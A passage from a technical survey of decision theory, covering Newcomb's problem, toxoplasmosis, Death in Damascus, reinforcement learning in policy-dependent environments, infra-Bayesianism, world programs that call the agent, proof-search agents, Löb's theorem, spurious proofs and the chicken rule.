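| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Once an agent has signed, the penalty makes one-boxing $1,000 better than two-boxing, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing and puts the million in the box. A causal agent signs because this raises its expected payoff from $501,000 to $700,000. An evidential agent already intends to take one box, so it sees no reason to pay for the contract. If the offer came after the forecast, the causal agent would refuse as well, since signing could no longer affect what is in the box.

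Everitt and colleagues call the hidden states "full" and "empty", which is misleading because in their model an agent that signs finds the million in both. The hidden state is the forecast that the predictor would make if the agent did not sign.

The causal agent's decision also depends on the even prior. If q is its probability that the box will be full without a contract, refusing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so it signs only when q is below 0.699. A causal agent that expects the predictor to recognise it as a two-boxer would set q at about 0.01, value refusing at about $11,000, and pay up to about $989,000 for the contract.

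### Toxoplasmosis with a doctor

In the sequential version of toxoplasmosis, half of all agents carry the parasite, and the agent first decides whether to see a doctor. The visit costs 4 units of utility and removes any parasite. If the agent stays away, the following happens:

- An infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, at a cost of 10. Otherwise it meets a kitten, and falls ill afterwards.
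- A healthy agent always meets the kitten.
- An agent that meets the kitten may pet it, which is worth 1. The model expects 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones to do so.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away, pet the kitten | −6.1 | −6.9 | −4.4 |
| Stay away, do not pet | −4.3 | −3.5 | −5 |

The action-evidential agent initially assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill at once and 0.6 to meeting the kitten. If it meets the kitten and does not pet it, the probability that it is infected is 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21. Staying away from the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3, so the agent goes.

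The policy-evidential agent already takes into account that it will not pet the kitten. This changes the probability of falling ill at once to 10/31 and the probability of meeting the kitten to 21/31. Staying away is now worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5, so the agent does not see the doctor. Everitt and colleagues' appendix misprints the probability of falling ill at once as 20/31, which would make the two probabilities add up to more than 1, but their final calculation uses the correct 10/31.

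The figure of −3.5 depends on a modelling detail outside the story. Every run has two acts, so an agent that has already fallen ill must still perform an "empty" act with no consequences. Leike and Everitt's code gives this act two versions, each with probability 0.5, and the policy prescribes one of them. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half of the runs in which the agent fell ill at once, which makes staying away look safer than it is. If the empty act has only one version, with probability 1, the chance of falling ill at once becomes 20/41. Staying away is then worth −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

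Everitt and colleagues explain the original result differently, saying that the policy-evidential agent considers what it would do in hypothetical situations, most of which never arise. But their formula conditions only on acts that occur in a run. An infected agent that falls ill at once never meets the kitten, so its run is compatible with any policy about petting.

The model needs the decision rule as a separate variable to condition on what the agent *would* do. Suppose 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have the rule of not petting. An agent with that rule is infected with probability 0.2. Staying away is then worth −2, and the agent skips the doctor for the reason Everitt and colleagues give. So a modeller using the policy-evidential theory should include only one version of each act that has no consequences, and decide whether the hidden state influences the agent's rule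 or only its acts.

### Whether each theory loses somewhere

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers get the most utility. By this test, CDT fails in the versions of Newcomb's problem, and the evidential theories fail in the versions of toxoplasmosis. They conclude that neither approach is the final answer.

A causal theorist can object that the test doesn't separate doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, a distinction Wells draws in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. One-boxers are richer, but they usually face a full box, while two-boxers usually face an empty one. Wells considers this a good reply for CDT. He also constructs a different problem in which, he argues, EDT's followers do worse and unequal opportunities don't explain why.

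The test must also be stated more exactly, because the obvious ways of comparing the acts do not support both of Everitt and colleagues' verdicts, which are to one-box in Newcomb's problem and to pet the kitten. Comparing the average payoffs of people who choose each act favours one-boxing, but it also favours leaving the kitten alone. Petting does better if the hidden state is held fixed, but so does two-boxing. Sjölander's method of imposing a decision theory on a whole population can give both verdicts, because imposing the theory would change the predictor's forecasts but not the infection rate. On this measure, the policy-evidential agent in the doctor example expects −3.5 from staying away but receives −5 on average.

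Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that neither kind of agent has a world model that includes the agent itself. Their causal graph therefore omits the logical connection between an agent and its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. A modeller can still put the correlation into μ, and an evidential agent will then cooperate, but it will not have inferred the correlation from the two programs being identical.

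*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this gap. The paper's agent assigns probabilities to "universes", each describing the agent's own policy and everything around it. The agent updates these probabilities on its own actions as well as its observations. If it is sure that its opponent is an exact copy, conditioning on its own cooperation rules out every universe in which the copy defects. It therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

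The modeller does not have to add this correlation separately. Meulemans and colleagues start from a prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a similar agent, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts, and notes that people usually assume, without proof, that this approach fails.

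Meulemans and colleagues' agent remains evidential because it conditions on its next act. If its beliefs matched the frequencies in the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem, it would still refuse to pet the kitten.

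## Stating problems for an agent that learns from repeated play

The sequential agents above start with a finished model of their world. A learning agent has to estimate what its acts are worth from the payoffs it receives, so the modeller needs an environment that it can play many times. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, define one called a Newcomblike decision process. It has five parts:

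- a set of states and a set of acts
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the probabilities of the next state
- a reward function R(s, a, π), which may also depend on the next state
- a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards

The policy π gives the probability of each act in each state. In a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, the transition function T and the reward function R depend on the state and the act but not on π. If they also depend on π, the environment can respond to the agent's probabilities as well as to its acts.

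Bell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks careful or aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. On careful days, it has fewer accidents and slightly longer trips. But if everyone knows the car is always careful, other drivers cut in front of it and its trips become much longer. The daily experiment measures the effect of an act under a fixed policy, but not the effect of changing the policy.

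To turn a story into such an environment, the modeller specifies the rewards of every act under every policy, including acts that the policy never takes. If all rounds are alike, one state is enough. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and forecasts one-boxing with that same probability, using its own random draw. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth

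p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is always to one-box, which is worth 10. Yet under every policy, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing.

### What a value learner can converge to

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate, while still trying the others occasionally. If it nearly always one-boxes, the box is full even on the rare rounds when it takes both. It receives 15 on those rounds and 10 on the others, so it shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor then stops filling the box, and the learner ends up with 5 per round.

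Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it becomes greedy in the limit, any policy it converges to must be *strongly ratifiable* in the states it keeps visiting. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy were not strongly ratifiable in those states, the learner would eventually find a better act and abandon the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box.

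If the learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that the acts it continues to take have equal values. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that stops two-boxing early can keep one-boxing.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but it need not be good. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws its action from the same policy. Both receive 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable, but their expected rewards are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

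The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor reading the agent's probabilities. If the predictor can predict each act with fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomises, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, and a standard learner learns that one-boxing is better. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the maximum-expected-utility solution in their experiments on Newcomb's problem.

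### Death in Damascus

In a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already decided to go wherever he predicts the agent will be. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If the agent flees with probability a, the solution depends on what Death can foresee:

| Death's forecast depends on | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Best policy |
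|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's probabilities | 10a | 10(1 − a) | a = 1/2, worth 5 |
| The actual act | 0 | 0 | All policies are worth 0 |
| Neither: Death goes to Damascus with probability q | 10(1 − q) | 10q | Go where Death is less likely to be |

If Death sees only the probabilities, the policy is worth 20a(1 − a), which is highest at a = 1/2. This is also the only ratifiable policy, because an agent that is more likely to choose one city would do better in the other. If Death can foresee the result of the agent's coin flip, randomising doesn't help. If his choice is unrelated to the agent's, randomising never helps, and it reduces the agent's chance of survival unless q is 1/2.

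The best policy can differ from the ratifiable one. Suppose the journey reduces the payoff by 1, whether or not the agent survives. When Death reads the probabilities, fleeing is worth 9 − 10a and staying is still worth 10a, so the only ratifiable policy is a = 0.45, worth 4.5. The policy as a whole is worth 19a − 20a², which peaks at 4.5125 when a = 0.475. A value learner that converges therefore gets slightly less than it would under the best policy.

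Without continuity, a problem may have no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if there is a tie. An even mix is still worth 5, the most possible, but it is not ratifiable because Death would then be in Damascus and fleeing would be safe. No other policy is ratifiable either. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic because even a predictor with the agent's code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by sampling.

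### When learning never settles

An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate except on a small fraction ε of rounds, when it explores. In Death in Damascus, it cannot converge to a policy if it keeps exploring, because it never mixes evenly between the two cities. It might still visit each city half the time by switching back and forth, but at any given moment it would strongly favour one city. Death can foresee which one, so the learner's average reward would be close to 0 instead of the 5 it would get by randomising evenly.

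A softmax learner can mix acts, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the act's estimated value and τ is a "temperature" that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If the agent flees with probability a, fleeing is worth 10 − 5a and staying is worth 10a, so the ratifiable policy is to flee two thirds of the time. This is also the best policy, worth about 6.67, compared with 5 for always fleeing.

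The temperature in round n was n^(−α), and each value of α was tested in at least 20,000 runs. A run counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. The learner converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose them equally often. Near that policy, choosing an act slightly more often makes it more rewarding, so the learner drifts away. They prove that the learner almost surely never converges.

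A simpler example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the learner's probabilities, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, whereas an even mix averages −3. But paper beats a predictable rock, so the learner doesn't keep playing rock. In five ε-greedy runs, the learner oscillated between acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe neither kind of learner settles in this game, but they have not proved it.

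These failures come from assigning values to acts. Bell and colleagues note that learners that assign values directly to policies usually converge to the best policy they consider. Such a learner would one-box in their version of Newcomb's problem. It is unclear how practical the approach is for larger problems.

### Preparing for the worst environment

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, also evaluates whole policies. The agent considers a set of environments without assigning probabilities to them, and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility across the set is highest. In an example from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent chooses the second because its probability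 of paying out is at least 0.4.

This caution can lose a lot of reward. In another experiment in the same paper, the more rewarding machine had a catastrophic trap in 1% of worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent that was given the 1% figure.

The environments in the set respond only to acts, so the modeller needs a way to represent a predictor that responds to the policy. Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Belief functions and decision theory*, use three steps:

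1. Write a separate environment for each deterministic policy that the predictor might forecast.
2. In each environment, give the agent infinite reward if it ever acts contrary to the forecast.
3. Evaluate each of the agent's policies by its worst environment.

An environment in which the agent can disprove the forecast is never the worst one, so the only environments that matter are those in which the agent cannot disprove it. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets a similar effect without infinite rewards. It measures outcomes as losses and treats any contradiction of the forecast as logically impossible, so a contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss.

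In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one environment has a full box and the other an empty box. A one-boxer contradicts the forecast in the empty-box environment, so its worst case is $1,000,000. A two-boxer contradicts the forecast in the full-box environment, so its worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

Policies in Appel and Kosoy's theory are deterministic, so an agent that wants to randomise must use a device in its environment, and the modeller must say whether Death can predict the device's output. If the agent can buy an unpredictable coin for 1 unit, using it in Death in Damascus is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while choosing either city without it is worth 0.

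### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

The encoding fails for transparent boxes when the predictor foresees the agent's response to a full box perfectly. The correct payoffs differ from the worst cases in the encoding:

| If full | If empty | Correct payoff | Worst case in the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | $0 |
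| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the environment's forecast is "both boxes, whatever the agent sees", the box is empty, and an agent with the policy in the second row takes both boxes as forecast. The forecast is false, because the agent would take one box if it saw the million, but the agent never sees the million and so never disproves it. This policy therefore ties with always taking both boxes.

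Gelb's condition of *pseudocausality* excludes such cases. It requires an optimal policy π* such that any policy that agrees with π* in every situation that can arise under that policy is also optimal. Here, always taking both boxes produces only the history "empty box, take both", which is consistent with the policy in the second row but earns far less.

Appel and Kosoy find that the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, and blackmail like the honest researcher's demand over a possible scandal are all pseudocausal. They explain that perfect prediction causes no trouble when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it, as when it refuses to pay a blackmailer. If the predictor wrongly expects payment, the demand arrives and the agent can disprove the forecast by refusing. Perfect prediction does cause trouble when the agent gives something up in a good situation to make that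 situation possible, because a false forecast can then keep the agent out of it.

A small chance of error restores pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that would take one box on seeing the million can now contradict a false forecast. In Gelb's version, the two policies that take both boxes on seeing an empty one still tie in a single round. Over many rounds, an environment that always makes the false forecast loses weight, because the chance that the agent has not yet contradicted it falls to 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. Taking one box on seeing the million then becomes the better policy.

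Gelb's theorem is that, in a pseudocausal problem, policies that are optimal for the encoding as discounting approaches zero are also optimal for the original problem in that limit. A learner whose hypotheses include the encoding must therefore converge to one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem to have low regret.

Appel and Kosoy can also represent the perfect predictor by treating contradiction as possible but infinitely unlikely. They prove that, for a single policy-dependent environment, their general theory chooses the same policies as UDT if changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. This condition excludes a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever. They acknowledge that the result assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. The same limitation applies to the 2026 infra-Bayesian implementation. Its agent chose the best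 policy in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, but the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested planning rather than learning.

### Taylor's result on updateless and causal policies

An environment can also contain a simulation of the agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) studies agents learning in environments that respond to what the agent would hypothetically do. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) shows how an agent could reason causally about simulations of itself.

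In Taylor's environments, the agent sees only its current observation and remembers nothing earlier, so it may be unable to tell whether it is the original or a simulation. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it weights each state that fits its observation by the expected number of times it will be in that state. Taylor proves that if a policy is the best overall, as UDT requires, then every act the agent might take under it is best by CDT's standard with these weights, holding the rest of the policy fixed.

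To prove this, Taylor considers moving a little probability from one act to another after a given observation. The policy's value changes in proportion to the difference between the two acts' values, summed over the states that match the observation and weighted by how often the agent is in each. These weights are the SIA weights, up to a constant. If a different act had a higher expected value under CDT, moving probability towards it would improve the policy, so the original policy would not have been the best.

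With Bell and colleagues' payoffs for Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains 10 if the agent is the simulation and loses 5 if it is the original. Each state occurs once, so the two have equal weight and one-boxing is ahead by 2.5 on average. The two effects sum to 5, which is also the rate at which the policy's value, 5 + 5p, rises with p. Bell and colleagues' learner compares only the rewards of its real acts, so it counts the loss of 5 but not the gain of 10.

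The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. A discussion of *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives a counterexample in which a driver comes to two exits that look the same and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the best policy is never to exit. But if his policy is always to exit, he can be sure he is at the first exit. If he drove on once, he would leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so a driver who follows CDT keeps to the worse policy.

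## Writing the world as a program that calls the agent

The programs in the earlier sections sample the agent's act from a distribution that the modeller supplies. A *world program* instead calls the agent's own code, the *agent program*, wherever the story depends on what the agent does, and returns a payoff. Wei Dai introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine.

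*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) gives the simplest version. Two deterministic programs, world() and agent(), take no inputs, and agent() can read the source code of both. The programmer has to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a number as possible, without knowing which world() will call it.

### Three stories as code

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

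```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first line of the body puts $1,000 in the transparent box. The second line represents the predictor, which runs the agent's program and leaves the opaque box empty if the result is 2. The third line represents the agent's actual choice and pays out the contents of the opaque box, plus the $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes. Both calls run the same deterministic program, so they return the same number and the predictor is never wrong. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, world() can return the average payoff over correct and incorrect forecasts.

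The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy also needs two calls:

```
def world():
    mine  = agent()
    other = agent()
    if mine == "C": return 2 if other == "C" else 0
    return 3 if other == "C" else 1
```

The first two lines get each player's move. The third gives the payoffs for cooperating, and the last those for defecting. The code contains all four payoffs from the story, but it can return only 2 or 1.

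The toxoplasmosis problem can be written in one line, with 1 standing for petting the kitten: `return -10 * 0.5 + (1 if agent() == 1 else 0)`. This reproduces CDT's values of −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. Unlike the predictor's line in Newcomb's problem, the infection term does not call the agent, which is how the code distinguishes a parasite from a predictor. The program omits the 80% and 20% petting rates because they describe other people. The translation is fair only if the parasite does not affect the agent's own code.

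An agent that observes something before acting needs an input. In Dai's example, counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads.

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and agent("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(agent, "heads") == "pay":
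        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, paying leaves an average balance of (0 + 10,100) / 2 = $5,050, and refusing leaves $100. Paying is still better with a poor predictor, as long as paying raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point. The agent is updateless because it chooses its output for "heads" by looking at both runs of the program, including the one in which the coin lands tails.

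### An agent that searches for proofs

Dai did not specify how the agent works out what its output would lead to, and left that job to an undefined "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev replaced it with a search for formal proofs, here in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers:

```
def agent():
    search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form
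        "agent() == a implies world() == u"
    return the a from the theorem with the largest u
```

The agent reasons about world() without running it, because running it would call agent() again, which would run world() again, without end. If the search finds no theorem of this form, the agent returns some default act.

In Newcomb's problem this agent takes one box, and the argument is short:

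1. PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000" and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000". Both follow from the code of world() alone, so the proofs are short and the search finds them.
2. The largest u that the agent finds is therefore at least 1,000,000.
3. The agent returns the act named in the theorem with that u, which makes the "if" part of the theorem true. If PA proves only truths, world() really does return u.
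4. The world program returns 1,000,000 or more only when agent() returns 1.

The theorem about two-boxing is also true, because in formal logic "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take both boxes. For the same reason, "agent() == 2 implies world() == u" is true for every u, including a billion. This does not mislead the agent, because it cannot prove the version with a billion. If it could, it would return 2 and get $1,000, and PA would have proved something false.

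For the same reason, the agent cannot prove in advance that it will take one box, except perhaps with a proof so long that the search ends before the agent can use it. If it found a shorter proof, it could derive that it does not take both boxes, and then that taking both pays a billion. Proving its own choice would also mean proving that the search will find nothing better, which would require assuming that its own proof system is consistent. So even with both complete source codes, the agent cannot tell which of its options is impossible. Slepnev offers this as an account of what it means to say that a deterministic agent could have acted otherwise.

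The account covers only the agent's own options, because its protection comes from the agent acting on what it proves. Soares and Fallenstein apply a similar search to a program that always outputs "Low" when "High" or "Medium" would have given a better result. PA easily proves that this program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that outputting "Medium" leads to the best result. The search may then recommend "Medium", although "High" is better.

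### What proofs add to substituting constants

Proofs seem unnecessary for the programs above. The agent could replace every call to agent() with 1 and run the result, do the same with 2, and compare the outcomes. When a reader suggested this, Slepnev agreed that his method adds little for such worlds. The method matters when the world contains a different program that gives the same output as agent().

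Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, rewrites Newcomb's problem to show this:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs agent2(), which always returns the same value as agent() but may otherwise differ from it. Substituting constants for agent() changes only the last line, so the contents of the opaque box stay fixed and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If an agent that searches for proofs can prove that agent() == agent2(), the two theorems from the original problem follow in a few more steps, and it takes one box.

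Dai had already drawn this distinction. The *computational* consequences of an output are its effects on programs that call the agent's algorithm, and the *logical* consequences also include effects on programs that call something equivalent. The equivalence can be partial, since a subroutine that returns only the first bit of the agent's output also depends on the agent.

This removes one obstacle to drawing a logical graph, the need to find every instance of the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the proofs identify these instances, since any proof about the payoff has to trace how the agent's output affects the world, however the programmer disguised the connection. But no program can decide in every case whether two other programs give the same output, so an agent will miss some programs equivalent to its own. A predictor that works from statistics about people may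 have no provable connection to the agent's code. If the agent can neither compute such a prediction nor relate it to its own output, it proves no payoff for either act and falls back on its default.

### Which calls count as the agent

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* uses world programs to separate causal from updateless decision theory. Its causal agent evaluates as much of the world program as it can. Whenever a function takes too long to run, the agent replaces the result with an unknown. This always happens with a copy of the agent, because an agent cannot finish simulating itself. The payoff is then a formula containing the agent's own output and some unknowns, and the agent picks its output using fixed probabilities for the unknowns. In world2(), where x is the predictor's output, the formula is

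payoff = $1,000,000 if x = 1, plus $1,000 if the agent's output is 2.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever the probability that x = 1. The updateless agent differs only in that it also looks for proofs that an unknown equals its own output. Once it proves that x is its own output, its only options are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

The causal agent's verdict therefore depends on how the modeller writes the second call. If both calls go to the same function, the agent treats both as its own output and, as a commenter on the post noticed, cooperates with its copy. To get the usual causal verdict, the modeller has to give the second function a different name, even if its code is the same.

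| World program | Causal agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor calls agent() | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor calls agent2() | Both boxes | One box, if it proves the equivalence |
| Copy's dilemma, both moves call agent() | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Copy's dilemma, other move calls copy() | Defect | Cooperate, if it proves the equivalence |

A causal theorist should not accept the first and third rows as translations of the stories, because she holds that only her own act is up to her. She would want a program that marks that act. Nesov considers one, world3(action), which takes the agent's act as a parameter while the predictor still runs agent2(). He warns that a visible parameter can bias the agent toward that one route from act to payoff, so that it neglects the route through agent2(). He recommends substituting agent() for the parameter and letting the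 agent recover every dependence by proof. In the code, their disagreement comes down to a single line, where the causal theorist would keep the parameter because she thinks it correctly describes what she controls.

### Löb's theorem

Proof search has a serious weakness, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and PA can therefore state facts about its own proofs. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains, □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence that some number encodes a PA proof of P. The theorem is:

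If PA proves "□P implies P", then PA proves P.

PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction: if PA proves that it is consistent, it proves a contradiction.

The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume PA proves "□P implies P".

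1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Putting these together, it proves P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by the assumption P is then true. This establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is L itself.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves L. It can then verify that L is provable, and it concludes P.

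### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use these two programs:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

def agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(agent() == 5 implies world() == x) and
         (agent() == 10 implies world() == y)"
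    if some proof has x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes $10 unless it can prove that $5 is better, but it always takes $5 if its proof search is long enough.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The search finds the proof, 5 is greater than 0, and the agent takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take $10, and a false statement implies anything.
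3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the two source codes, so PA can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. More thought or experience will not correct the mistake, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

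They admit their example is slightly rigged, because a proof can only push the agent towards $5. But an agent that treats its options alike can still fail if it settles for the first proof it finds. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that goes through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves. The paper's theorem implies that this agent takes $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. So it takes $5 if it starts with $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, and $10 if it starts with $10 for the ten. For the argument to work, PA must be able to prove facts about this order. Otherwise PA could not derive that the agent will act on a proof from the fact that the proof exists.

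Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its limit on proof length is high enough for it to prove "agent() == 10 implies world() == 10". It compares all the theorems it finds, so no spurious theorem with a smaller payoff can outrank that one. But the agent's design doesn't guarantee that the limit is high enough.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows how a seemingly harmless agent design can go wrong, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks that it is valid, and takes the act that it shows to be best. A malicious search program can always supply a valid proof that leads the agent to take 5 instead of 10. The same thing can happen by accident. If world() performs a long calculation before returning 10, the genuine proof has to follow that calculation while the spurious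 proof can skip it, so a search that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first. If the long calculation returned 0 instead, the agent might take the right act because of a spurious proof.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) adds an instruction devised by Nesov and removes the length limit. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether any given program will ever stop. If the agent asks it about a program that searches through all proofs of some sentence, the answer reveals whether the sentence is provable. World and agent can both call the oracle, and the agent follows three steps:

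1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff u for each act a such that PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u". If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A proof that the agent won't take some action would make the agent take that action. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists.

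Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. First, PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, which again follows from the code of world() alone. Second, PA proves no other payoffs. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing pays $42. One-boxing cannot pay both $42 and $1,000,000, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By step 1 the agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. Step 2 therefore finds only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 payoffs, and step 3 selects one box.

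The rule also blocks the argument for taking $5. Suppose PA proved that taking $10 pays nothing. PA also proves that taking $10 pays $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. A proof of P would now make P false, so the argument can no longer show that P is true if PA proves it, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

Searching from the top down has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen proves that if the designer knows only the acts and the possible payoffs, trying the highest possible payoff first for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best result for the agents he studies. If PA proved that the agent avoids an act, it would also prove that the act leads to the highest payoff. The agent would then take an act of this kind, contradicting PA.

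Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. They test it on the earlier case of the blackmailer who studies an agent's original source code. The agent first considers the best outcome, in which no threat arrives. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because the blackmailer threatens agents that pay. But PA proves that refusing does, since the code the blackmailer studied would also refuse, so the agent refuses. The next section replaces this agent's code with formulas of provability logic.

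### What the repair costs

No computer can contain a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not provide a practical algorithm. A program that could run would again need a length limit, and Slepnev objects that the world program gives no basis for choosing one. The limit also matters when a predictor has less computing power than the agent, a case discussed later.

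The guarantee depends on the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove. Someone outside the system can therefore know that the agent will take one box, but the agent can't prove it. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that the agent has to undermine its own self-knowledge, and notes that the agent might delete the chicken rule if it could edit its code. A modeller can write worlds in which an agent does worse because it has the rule.

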